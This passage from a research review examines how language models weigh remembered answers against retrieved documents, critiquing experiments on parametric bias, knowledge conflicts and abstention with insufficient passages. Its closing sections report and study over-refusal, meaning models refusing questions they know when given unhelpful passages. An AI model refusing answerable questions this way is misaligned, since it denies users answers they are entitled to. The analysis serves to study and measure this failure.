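When the document contained the remembered answer, retention was 4 to 11 percentage points higher for Llama2-7B and 2 to 10 points higher for Mixtral. These differences are large relative to retention otherwise, which was close to zero. The table's first two columns are calculated from the overall rates, differences and group sizes that the researchers report for Llama2-7B. The other columns give its retention across all conflicts, before and after the two document changes described below.

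| Question set | Answer not in document | Answer in document | All conflicts | All, answer masked | All, answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.2% | 4.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| NewsQA | 0.5% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| TriviaQA | 2.5% | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| SearchQA | 0.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
| HotpotQA | 0.2% | 10.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

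Kortukov and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant in every case, but their test does not establish this. It compares how often the models answered correctly, not how often they retained an answer. They also describe the final p-value as the probability of getting exactly the observed number of correct answers. With several hundred questions, any exact number of correct answers has a probability below 5%, so almost any result would look significant. The raw counts are more convincing. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B retained about 58 of 615 answers that appeared in the document and about 39 of 6,303 that did not, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

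Whether memory caused the difference is less clear. The prompt told the model to extract its answer from the document, and a model can't extract "Beyoncé" from a document that doesn't contain her name. Even a reader with no memory of halftime shows would therefore answer "Beyoncé" more often when the text includes her name.

In a hand check of 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions, 13 were wrong answers taken from the document. Incorrect updates made up 21.4% of all replies, which suggests that ordinary misreadings of this kind occurred in roughly 3% of conflicts. By the same calculation as in the table, Mixtral gave its remembered answer in about 10.5% of the cases where the document contained it. Remembering a name therefore probably makes a model more likely to choose it, but Beyoncé is also a more plausible wrong answer than most names in the passage, because she performed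 at the same show.

Kortukov and colleagues had the data for a better test, because five models answered the same questions closed-book, but they do not report it. Suppose one model remembers Beyoncé and another remembers Madonna. If both read the Coldplay document, the second model's rate of answering "Beyoncé" shows how likely a model is to take that name from the document when it did not already remember it as the answer.

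### Masking the answer and adding it

In one experiment, the researchers also tested whether the mention itself mattered by masking the remembered answer in the documents, replacing its first token (a word or part of a word) with a space. Retention fell by at most 1.8 points in the three main models. Masking could not have lowered the overall rate by much more, because most documents didn't contain the remembered answer. In Llama2-7B, masking brought retention close to the rate for documents that had never contained the answer.

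Masking the name lowered retention, so the words themselves must matter. This would not have happened if the only difference were that documents mentioning the remembered answer belong to harder questions. However, masking removes both a reminder of what the model remembers and a string it could copy without remembering anything, so it does not show which of the two matters.

Masking also did not improve the models' accuracy, which stayed about the same or fell by up to 1.8 points. When "Beyoncé" was masked, the models mostly gave a different wrong answer. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that the models could not read some of these documents well enough to answer correctly, masked or not. If so, the mention often determined which wrong answer they gave but had little effect on whether they were wrong.

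In the other experiment, the researchers added the remembered answer between the document and the question, after the words "Unrelated text". For a question about which radio station besides the BBC would broadcast a game, they added "talkSPORT". This raised Llama2-7B's retention by 4.4 to 11.6 points and Mixtral's by 2.7 to 9.9 points. It also lowered accuracy more than the natural mentions seem to have. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 77.3%.

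Kortukov and colleagues take this as further evidence of parametric bias, but they did not test a different wrong answer for comparison. Any radio station placed just before the question might have distracted the model. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models are more likely to output a word that appears in the prompt, even a random word unrelated to the question, an effect they call *contextual entrainment*. A random word would still rarely become the answer, because its probability starts so low, but a plausible wrong radio station could. The comparison therefore needs a wrong answer of the same kind, but one the model did not give closed-book.

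The SQuAD results make distraction a more likely explanation. Llama2-7B retained its answer 4.2% of the time when the original document contained it, and 12.0% of the time when the researchers added it to every document and labeled it unrelated. A bare phrase next to the question seems easier to copy than a name in a sentence that gives it another role.

Even with the missing comparison, the conclusion would depend on whether effects are measured in percentage points or log-odds, because a remembered answer starts out more probable than an arbitrary one. If adding "talkSPORT" raised errors by ten percentage points and adding a station the model had not named raised them by four, the effects of memory and mention could still be independent in log-odds.

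### Larger models, worked examples and further training

Kortukov and colleagues repeated both comparisons with Llama2-70B, which has ten times as many parameters as Llama2-7B. Adding the remembered answer raised retention by an average of 4.8 points in the larger model and 7.9 in the smaller one, and the researchers suggest that size might reduce the bias. But the difference between documents that naturally contained the answer and those that did not was similar for both models, averaging 6.7 points for the larger and 7.3 for the smaller. The researchers ran only the larger model in a compressed form, so the two differed in more than size.

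The two results differed even more in GPT-3.5. Adding the answer raised its retention of the wrong answer by 2.6 points on average, while natural mentions raised it by 10.4. The model seems to have been less affected by text labelled as unrelated, but it still kept its wrong answer more often when a real document mentioned it.

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) later tested 26 models and found that larger models tend less to repeat a sentence from the prompt. If the added answer was mainly a distraction, it should have affected the larger model less, and it did. The effect of natural mentions may have a different cause, or the questions that stronger models get wrong may be harder to answer from the document.

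Worked examples in the prompt mostly improved accuracy but did not remove the bias. The researchers gave the Llama models two or five examples and the Mistral and Mixtral models eight. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, the effect of a natural mention grew from 9.5 to 20.8 points in Llama2-70B and from 9.5 to 18.2 in Mixtral.

Further training worked better. Kortukov and colleagues trained Llama2-7B separately on examples from each question set, and the average effect of a natural mention fell from 7.3 to 2.3 points, while the effect of adding the answer fell from 7.9 to 4.3. On TriviaQA, however, the trained model retained slightly more answers than before, and the added text affected it more.

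### How this differs from a failure to abstain

Parametric bias is related to interference but distinct from it. The documents in Kortukov and colleagues' study always contained the right answer, so abstaining was a mistake, and the prompt did not offer it as an option. The researchers counted abstentions as incorrect updates. Five of the 100 errors they inspected were abstentions in which Mixtral wrongly replied that the document did not contain the answer.

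The effect could be smaller here than in the Frankenstein case because the document also contains the right answer. It explicitly names Coldplay as the headliner, which gives the model an alternative to "Beyoncé". "Mary Shelley travelled to Geneva in 1816" contains no alternative to Mary Shelley, so a model avoids answering with her name only if it notices that the passage does not support the answer. But a model with an explicit option to abstain may use it readily when no answer stands out. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these matters more.

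Questions were also included only if the remembered answer was wrong, and models may hold wrong answers less firmly than right ones. *ClashEval* found that models kept their own answer 21% to 59% of the time when it was right and the document was wrong, but only 4% to 7% of the time when it was wrong and the document was right. Some of this difference may come from the false documents being less believable. Still, memory could influence a model more when it knows who wrote *Frankenstein* than when it wrongly remembers who headlined the Super Bowl.

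Documents probably often contain a model's wrong remembered answer. Kortukov and colleagues took questions whose answers change over time and checked whether each model's closed-book answer appeared on the web page that gave the current answer. It appeared on 23% to 34% of the pages, depending on the model, and about half of the answers that appeared were wrong. A page about a country's president, for example, usually names earlier presidents too.

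### Does memory or the document win?

The low retention rates surprised Kortukov and colleagues because an earlier study had found much higher ones. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question in a passage with another name of the same type. For instance, they changed a passage about the First World War to say that the United States had declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany". They tested only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. A model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time.

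Longpre and colleagues replaced every occurrence of the original answer, so "Germany" no longer appeared in the passage. A model can therefore give a remembered answer even when the passage doesn't mention it. In the four-cell table, this is the effect of knowledge alone, although their passages stated a false answer instead of giving none.

Much of this memory came from the models' recent training on question-and-answer pairs. The *memorisation ratio* is how often a model gave the original answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either the original or the replacement. It was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also appeared in the training set, but only 1.5% on those whose answers had not. The ratio was also higher in models trained with less relevant passages, presumably because they had learned that the passage often didn't help. Adding altered passages to the training data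 reduced the ratio from 27.1% to 1.9%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, proposed that the altered passages were unconvincing. They gave eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, passages that contradicted answers the models had given from memory. Some passages had a name replaced, as in the earlier study. ChatGPT wrote the others to argue for a false answer, for example that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of France. The models often resisted the replaced names but readily accepted the passages ChatGPT wrote when those were the only evidence.

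One of Xie and colleagues' examples also fits parametric bias. The altered passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." They attribute this to the passage's incoherence, since the monument still points to the original city. But the passage also kept the word "Washington", so the replacement had not removed every mention of the remembered answer.

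They inspected 50 cases in which a model rejected a newly written passage. In 34 of them, the passage was ambiguous, its claim contradicted common sense, or the question strongly suggested the original answer. Models therefore rarely kept their original answer when a passage clearly and plausibly stated a different one. In other tests, models given one passage supporting each answer preferred the answer they already believed.

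A larger recent comparison supports the claim that convincing passages matter. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London", either as one sentence or as a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage made every model more likely to give the false answer, by 19 percentage points in the median model. Length alone does not explain this, because unrelated text about plant cells had a similar effect in some older models but made the false answer less likely in several newer ones.

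### Before and after a model commits to an answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tries to reconcile these results by arguing that they come from different situations. When a model has only a document to draw on, the result depends mainly on how convincing the document is. When the model also has its own answer, the result depends on how well it knows the fact. The instruction can override both factors.

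To test this, he used 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, divided into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each false document was a single sentence stating a wrong answer. Five models answered under three conditions:

- The message contained only the false sentence and the question.
- The same message also told the model what it had answered closed-book.
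- The model's closed-book answer appeared as its own earlier reply in the conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed.

The table's first three columns show how often the models gave the false answer in these conditions. The last two columns split the earlier-reply results by how well known the subject was.

| Model | Sentence alone | Own answer quoted | Own earlier reply | Earlier reply, least known third | Earlier reply, best known third |
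|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Quoting the model's own answer also puts the remembered words into the prompt, much as Kortukov and colleagues did when they placed them after "Unrelated text". Among recent models, this barely affected GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but it made DeepSeek and Llama about 15 points less likely to accept the false sentence. As in the earlier experiment, nobody tested quoting a different wrong answer.

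GPT-5.5 resisted more when the answer appeared as its own earlier reply, so the presence of the words cannot be the whole explanation. Committing to an answer may matter, as the study concludes. However, this was also the only condition in which the user said that a new source disagreed, and that warning could have made the model more careful even if it had not committed to an answer.

DeepSeek kept its own answer in only some of the cases outside its 53.4%. About a quarter of its replies gave neither answer; these included hedges and refusals. They are the closest thing to abstention in this experiment, but the study does not count abstentions separately.

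When the models saw only the false sentence, the subject's fame had little effect, except in Llama. After an earlier reply, four of the five models resisted 21 to 31 points more on well-known subjects, while Gemini showed almost no difference. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar pattern in 17 of their 31 models, which relied more on memory for the capitals of countries that people write about more often. They found no such relationship in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, possibly because a model trained on enough text knows even obscure capitals well.

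The study also compared questions the models had answered correctly closed-book with questions they had got wrong. When the prompt quoted Llama's own answer, Llama accepted the false sentence 56.6% of the time if that answer was right and 83.0% of the time if it was wrong. The difference was less than five percentage points for the other models. An experiment that uses only wrong remembered answers may therefore underestimate how strongly memory competes with a document, at least for Llama.

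### Telling the model which source to use

Changing the instruction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, the study gave the models the same false sentences with two different prompts. Told to answer only from the document, all five models gave the false answer in essentially every case. When they were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

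Smaller differences in wording can matter almost as much. In the experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B's rate of giving the remembered capital differed by 95 points between an ordinary question and an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". A measured preference for memory or for the document may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

The near-perfect compliance with "answer only from the document" also depends on the document being simple. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 followed a similar instruction much less reliably when passages absurdly contradicted its beliefs. Those passages were longer, and the model had to choose between four options, which probably included the answer it remembered.

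The opposite instruction, to rely only on the model's own knowledge, was also harder to follow with full passages. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 this instruction, it answered correctly 89.2% of the time with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. Under the same kind of instruction, GPT-5.5 had almost always rejected the single false sentences. The models and tasks differ, but a well-written passage is evidently much harder to ignore than a bare assertion.

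Another reason the document-only instruction was easy to obey in the May 2026 study is that every document stated an answer in nearly the same words as the question. A model could comply by copying that answer, and "The document does not say" was never the right reply.

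## Passages that are close to the question but do not answer it

The passage about Mary Shelley in Geneva names a writer of the right period, so a model might name her as the author of *Frankenstein* only because the text looks like part of an answer. Related but insufficient text would then make models abstain less often, whether or not they knew the answer.

### Sufficient and insufficient passages

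Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a passage sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. The answer does not have to be true, so a rater can apply the definition without knowing the correct answer. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same project, give an example in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (2025). The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is said to be named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the page is relevant but insufficient, because it does not name a laboratory.

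Human annotators labelled 115 question-passage pairs as sufficient or insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so the researchers used it to label three larger question sets. They also tried a cruder method, labelling a passage sufficient whenever it contained the right answer's words, which matched 81%. The precision and recall of that method imply that only about 7 of the 53 insufficient passages contained the answer. If the larger sets are similar, the results on insufficient passages mostly concern passages that do not mention the answer.

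Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and on 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. But some of the passages were sufficient to answer the question, and the models should have abstained less when given those. Gemini's rates come from FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, where 77.4% of the passages were sufficient. A model that abstained exactly when the passage was insufficient would have abstained on 22.6% of those questions, slightly more than Gemini's 18.6%.

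Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passage and 66.1% wrongly when the passage was insufficient. The first figure covers all the questions, but the second covers only those with insufficient passages. Those questions are probably harder, so the passages may not have caused the whole increase. On passages that humans had labelled insufficient, five models answered wrongly 15% to 40% of the time and abstained 50% to 73% of the time.

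The larger models also gave the right answer with 35% to 62% of the insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to memory, but some remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer closed-book. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model combined information from the passage with information from memory. One question was about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passage listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. A model might have memorized the role and still fail the closed-book test because it hasn't memorized the film's cast. The test would then classify the answer as unknown, even though the model used its memory to produce it.

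### Being on topic is not enough

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five passages that a search tool had ranked highly for the question but that did not contain the answer. Setiawan told the models to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and they answered at most 3% of the time, so a passage on the right topic does not always lead a model to answer.

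The models answered 41.6% of the time when one of the five passages stated a wrong answer, such as Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as the singer of a song. Setiawan counts these replies as failures because the passage is misleading. Most of them are not failures by the support standard, since 63% repeated the name that the altered passage supported.

Pagadala and colleagues tested a case in between, where the text contains part of what the question needs. Their questions required facts from several documents, and each model had already given a wrong closed-book answer to every question it received. Besides the on-topic control passages described earlier, the researchers built "partial" passages from documents that annotators had marked as evidence but that did not contain the answer. They matched the lengths of the two kinds. Abstention was lower with partial passages in all three models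 that abstained with any frequency:

| Model | On-topic control passages | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.8% | 27.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% |

The models had failed to give the right answers without a passage, so knowing them probably doesn't explain the difference. Parametric bias could have contributed, because the researchers removed the model's own wrong answer from the control passages but not from the partial ones. However, the models repeated that answer less often with partial passages. When the conversation included it as a tentative guess, it made up 58.6% of their answers with control passages and 29.5% with partial ones. Some of the extra answers may also have been justified, since several clues together can identify a person or place that no single clue names.

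### Pages that name only the category

A passage can also come close by giving an answer that is too general. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions about drugs. One question asks which disease lovastatin treats. The expected answer is a particular inherited form of hyperlipidemia (high levels of fat in the blood), but the page says only that the drug treats hyperlipidemia. *CLADE* calls a page about the right drug *family-only* if it names the broader category but not the answer, and *silent* if it names neither.

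Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". The four wrong diseases came from MONDO, a catalogue that arranges diseases into families. The main analysis used only questions whose wrong diseases were all close relatives of the right one, which left 215 questions with family-only pages and 160 with silent pages. The table shows how often three models abstained on each group, without and with the page. The last column is the change in abstention rate on family-only questions minus the change on silent ones, in percentage points.

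| Model | Family-only group, no page | Family-only group, with page | Silent group, no page | Silent group, with page | Difference between changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1% | 55.3% | 59.4% | 83.8% | −1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.5% | 18.1% | 11.2% | 45.0% | −22.1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 43.3% | 47.5% | 75.0% | −18.2 |

With the pages, Qwen abstained on 83.8% of the silent group and 55.3% of the family-only group, a gap of 28.5 points. Little of that gap can be attributed to the category name, because it was already 27.3 points before Qwen saw any page. The two groups contain different facts, and Qwen was readier to guess on the family-only group. Rayeed and colleagues therefore compared how much the pages changed abstention in each group. The difference in these changes was very small for Qwen but large for the other two models. It averaged 13.8 points across all three,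 with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 to 20.3.

The comparison depends somewhat on the choice of scale. In log-odds calculated from the rates in the table, a family-only page raised abstention less than a silent page did in all three models. The difference was about 0.3 for Qwen, 0.7 for OLMo and 0.8 for Granite.

Both kinds of page made these models abstain more often than they did with no page. A silent page, which had nothing useful in it, raised abstention by 28.5 points on average. A family-only page, which named the category, raised it by 14.7 points, about half as much. This counts against the suggestion that any context makes a model more confident.

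Family-only pages raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.7 points and the rate of correct answers by 6.1 points compared with silent pages. Some answers scored as wrong were true. For example, the page on the antibiotic moxifloxacin described it as a treatment for pneumonia, and the expected answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia. Two models answered Legionnaires' disease, which the drug also treats, but the database used for the questions does not list that use.

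Rayeed and colleagues then repeated the experiment with questions about which species eat, hunt, pollinate or live on which others. The models knew very little about these relationships. On the questions with family-only pages, Qwen answered 1.7% correctly closed-book, Granite 9.2% and OLMo 10.9%. Pages that named only the genus or family still lowered abstention by 14.3 points relative to silent pages, though most of this came from OLMo, where the difference was 31.7 points. When the models answered with family-only pages, they were right only 22% to 28% of the time, compared with 20% for choosing at random among the five species.

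One of these pages listed the genus *Antennaria* among the plants that caterpillars of the American painted lady butterfly eat. All five species offered as answers belonged to that genus. All three models abstained without the page. When given the page, Qwen still abstained, but OLMo and Granite each picked a different wrong species, so they were evidently guessing within the genus rather than recalling the answer.

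### Changing the page and keeping the question

Subtracting the closed-book results corrects for a model being more willing to answer one group of questions in general, but a page might still affect the two groups differently for other reasons. Rayeed and colleagues avoided this problem by editing pages. They took 130 drug questions whose pages named the right answer and made two altered versions of each page. In one version, they replaced the answer with the name of its family, so that "familial hyperlipidemia" became "hyperlipidemia". In the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the answer.

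| Model | Abstention, sentence deleted | Abstention, family name kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 43.8% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 40.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.5% | 7.7% |

This is stronger evidence than the raw comparison because the question, the options and the model's knowledge of the fact are identical in both versions, so they cannot explain the average difference of 17.4 points. Qwen showed the largest effect here, although it had shown almost no effect in the comparison between groups once its closed-book replies were subtracted.

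The edits still don't establish Rayeed and colleagues' conclusion that the family name alone lowers abstention. Deleting the sentence also removes the statement that the drug treats something, and any other clues in the sentence. Replacing the answer with "a certain disease" would have removed only the category and kept the rest of the sentence.

The family name may also have given away the right option in some cases. Only 106 of the questions with named answers had four closely related wrong options, so at least 24 of the 130 edited questions had an unrelated disease as a wrong option. If the page mentions "hyperlipidemia" and only one option is a kind of hyperlipidemia, choosing that option is correct. The species questions have the same weakness. In one, the right answer was the fish *Hymenocephalus lethonemus* and the other four options belonged to other genera, so the genus name would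 have been enough to answer it. Replacing species names with genus names reduced abstention by 27.7 points compared with deleting the sentences, but raised correct answers by 21.0 points and wrong ones by only 6.7.

The increase in wrong answers is therefore a more conservative measure of the harm. It was 5.1 points for the drug questions, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

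The prompt in these experiments did not include an instruction to answer only from the page. With an added instruction to abstain if the page gave only a broad category, abstention rose by 15.2 points on family-only pages and by 14.0 points on silent ones. The instruction made the models more cautious in general, but they were still 24 to 30 points less likely to abstain with family-only pages than with silent ones.

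The multiple-choice format probably also contributed. When the researchers asked 120 questions without options, no model gave the exact answer if the page named only the family, and 17.5% to 45% of the replies named the family instead. "Hyperlipidemia" is a good reply if that is all the page says, but it was not an option in the multiple-choice version.

### Some of the relevant law

In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) found that models did worse on Korean legal questions when given part of the necessary law than when given none of it, and they suggest that remembered law is the reason. In one question, a retired worker whose former employer has gone bankrupt asks whether the unpaid retirement pay must go through the bankruptcy procedure. The prompt includes an article of the bankruptcy act that makes "estate claims" payable at any time. The model has to choose which further article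 it needs, and the right choice is the one that defines estate claims. One option is always that no further law is needed. A model that chooses it here treats insufficient text as sufficient, which resembles a failure to abstain.

In the *partial* condition, the prompt contained some of the legal articles needed to answer the question. In the *insufficient* condition, it contained an article that courts cite alongside the needed ones but that does not answer the question. Six of seven model settings were less accurate in the partial condition than in the insufficient one. The exception was a version of Qwen3-30B that does not reason before replying. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort scored 65.1% in the partial condition and 75.6% in the insufficient condition, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 64.8% and 73.7%.

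The difference may not be real. The largest gap, GPT-5's 10.5 points, is only about 1.7 standard errors with 107 partial and 123 insufficient questions, even if the questions are treated as independent. They are not, because the researchers built all of them by varying 22 legal consultations. The partial questions also had to come from consultations that require several articles, which may be harder. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of abstention, since a model can recognise that the law is incomplete and then choose the wrong article.

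According to Jung and colleagues, keywords in the partial law may resemble what the model remembers, leading it to fill in the rest from memory. Cheng and colleagues had found that a passage can suppress remembered answers, so Jung and colleagues tested whether memory was involved by putting unrelated questions and answers about Chinese law before the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy in the partial condition rose by up to 4.4 points, or about five questions, with low reasoning effort and did not change meaningfully with minimal effort. Random strings of characters made almost no difference.

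This does not show that remembered law is the cause, because the researchers changed neither the keywords nor the model's knowledge and did not test what GPT-5 remembered about the statutes. Additional legal text might instead make a model more careful about legal sources. An invented legal code with the same structure would be a better test, because no model could remember it. If partial law still gave worse results than irrelevant law, the model must be treating a relevant article as a complete answer for some reason other than memory.

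### Shared words mistaken for support

A model might also treat a passage as support just because it shares words with the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, looked for this in fact-checking models, which label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Researchers build examples of the last category by pairing a claim with an empty placeholder, an unrelated passage, or a passage that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it.

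Qiu and colleagues trained copies of DeBERTa, a small language model, on these different kinds of example. They then tested the copies on 54 scientific claims with passages that human annotators had confirmed to be related but insufficient.

| Training examples of "not enough information" | Recognised as insufficient | Wrongly labelled supported | Wrongly labelled refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty placeholders | 0% | 87.0% | 13.0% |
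| Unrelated passages | 21.6% | 57.4% | 21.0% |
| Passages with many shared words | 69.1% | 14.2% | 16.7% |

They attribute the errors to the models mistaking passages that overlap with the claim for passages that are sufficient to settle it. This explanation is doubtful for the copy trained on placeholders, because that copy also failed to recognise unrelated passages as insufficient. It had apparently learned to treat any real text as settling the claim.

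The copy trained on unrelated passages fits the explanation better. It correctly classified almost all new unrelated passages as insufficient, and these shared about one word with the claim on average. It usually failed on the human-checked passages, which came from a pool that shared about six words with the claim on average.

Passage length may also matter. Another test used 114 insufficient passages from the same documents as the real evidence. The placeholder-trained copy recognised 89.8% of these as insufficient, compared with none of the earlier 54. The new passages averaged 24 tokens, compared with 217 in the earlier pool, so they may have looked more like placeholders.

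Larger models do not necessarily make this mistake. Qwen2.5-7B, with no training on the task, recognised 96.3% of the 54 passages as insufficient, partly because it overused that label. After training on placeholders alone, it recognised 1.1%. The way a model is trained to judge evidence can therefore lead it to treat related text as support, without changing what it remembers about the claims.

### What has to stay the same

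Adding Mary Shelley's name to a passage gives a model both the answer it remembers and a plausible candidate for the author of *Frankenstein*. A control passage that names no writer removes both. A better control would name another writer who was in Geneva, such as "Lord Byron travelled to Geneva in 1816." This sentence is similar in content and length to the one about Shelley, and neither establishes who wrote the novel. If a model that knows the author abstains less with Shelley than with Byron, the presence of a plausible writer cannot explain the difference.

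The names could still differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in text about *Frankenstein*, so the comparison also needs the two cells in which the model does not know the answer. In those cells, the true author's name should lower abstention no more than the other writer's name does.

The instruction, the available replies and the model's readiness to answer before it sees a passage all have to be the same in every condition. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the drug questions show why researchers need to record closed-book abstention as well as closed-book accuracy.

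Human annotators also need to check that each passage is insufficient, and to see any answer options while they do so. Qiu and colleagues had annotators check 250 passages selected as related but insufficient, and 10.8% supported or refuted the claim. Errors at that rate could create a difference of several points if they were more common among the questions whose answers the model knows.

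## Abstention on questions the model knows and questions it does not

No published experiment seems to vary both whether a model knows the answer and whether an insufficient passage mentions it, and then count abstentions. The closest studies use a closed-book test to sort questions by whether the model knows the answer, then give it unhelpful passages, but they do not vary whether those passages mention the answer. They can therefore show how much knowledge alone lowers abstention, which is the baseline for any claim of interference.

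In these studies, a model should answer from memory when the passages don't help, so abstaining on a question it knows counts as an error. Some of the studies call this error *over-refusal*. Abstaining would be correct if the model had been instructed to answer only from the passage.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, first sorted questions into four levels of knowledge by sampling models' closed-book answers. They counted the upper two levels as questions the model should answer and the lower two as ones it should refuse. They then gave the models sets of passages and varied how many were helpful. They chose unhelpful passages that resembled the question in meaning and wording.

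The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B refused Chinese questions. The figures for unknown questions follow from the other rates in the study.

| | No passages | Ten unhelpful passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Known questions** | 0% | 35.5% |
| **Unknown questions** | 5% | 37% |

With unhelpful passages, Qwen refused almost equally often whether or not it knew the answer. On known questions, these passages reduced its share of correct answers from about 78% to 14%. Qwen refused a third of these questions and was misled into answering half of them wrongly. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it refused no questions and answered 86% of all questions correctly.

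The reported rates imply only about 150 questions of each kind, so a real difference of ten points could have gone undetected. It is also unclear whether the unhelpful passages mentioned the answers. A passage that closely resembles a question may well contain the right name, so 35.5% could be an average of two very different rates, one for passages that mention the answer and one for passages that don't. Zhou and colleagues found that unhelpful passages made answers more accurate on questions the models knew only weakly. This could be because the passages mentioned the answers, or because the models refused questions they would have got wrong.

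### Overconfident and too cautious at once

Zhou and colleagues also report that unhelpful passages made models overconfident. They left refusals out when they measured confidence, so this finding concerns only the answers models gave and is compatible with the rise in refusals. Suppose a model refuses four questions that it knows and answers six others with wrong names from the passages, repeating the same name for a question almost every time the researchers sample a reply. That model refuses too often and is also far too sure of the answers it gives.

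Qwen's results fit this description. With ten unhelpful passages, it answered 64% of the questions, and only 17% of those answers were right, compared with 41% of its answers without passages.

The evidence for overconfidence is more mixed than for over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. When they measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed, unhelpful passages worsened a Llama model's score on English questions from 0.127 to 0.192, but Qwen's score on Chinese questions hardly changed (0.250 and 0.261). When they asked the models to state their confidence, unhelpful passages improved the scores in both languages with all four prompts, in one case from 0.445 to 0.139. Whether unhelpful passages make a model overconfident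 therefore depends on how one measures confidence.

### Training a model to use what it knows

Zhou and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen to refuse. They trained one copy, without any passages, to say it did not know when it could not answer a question correctly. They trained another with unhelpful passages to answer if it knew the answer and refuse if it did not. The table shows how often each copy refused when all ten passages were unhelpful. The last column is again calculated from the other rates.

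| Training | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 37% |
| Without passages | 67.8% | 76% |
| With unhelpful passages | 27.0% | 58% |

The copy of Qwen trained without passages learned to refuse partly based on what it knew. When tested without passages, it refused 10.5% of known questions and about 28% of unknown ones, but when given unhelpful passages, it refused most questions of both kinds. Only the copy trained with such passages kept a large gap between known and unknown questions, of about 31 percentage points. Qwen's knowledge could evidently guide its refusals when passages were unhelpful, but the original model made little use of that knowledge.

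### Whether the passage or knowledge decides

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, also found that models refuse questions they can answer, and they concluded that abstention depends mainly on the passage. They combined known and unknown questions with helpful and unhelpful passages, which gives four scenarios:

- **Known answer, helpful passage:** the passage gives an answer that differs from the one the model remembers, and the model should follow the passage.
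- **Unknown answer, helpful passage:** the model should again follow the passage.
- **Known answer, unhelpful passage:** the model should answer from memory.
- **Unknown answer, unhelpful passage:** the model should abstain.

A question counted as known if at least seven of ten closed-book answers were right, and as unknown if none were. The researchers left out the questions in between. They took some of the unhelpful passages at random from other questions. For the rest, they used the highest-ranked search result that did not contain the answer. The last two scenarios therefore correspond to the two cells in which the passage does not mention the answer.

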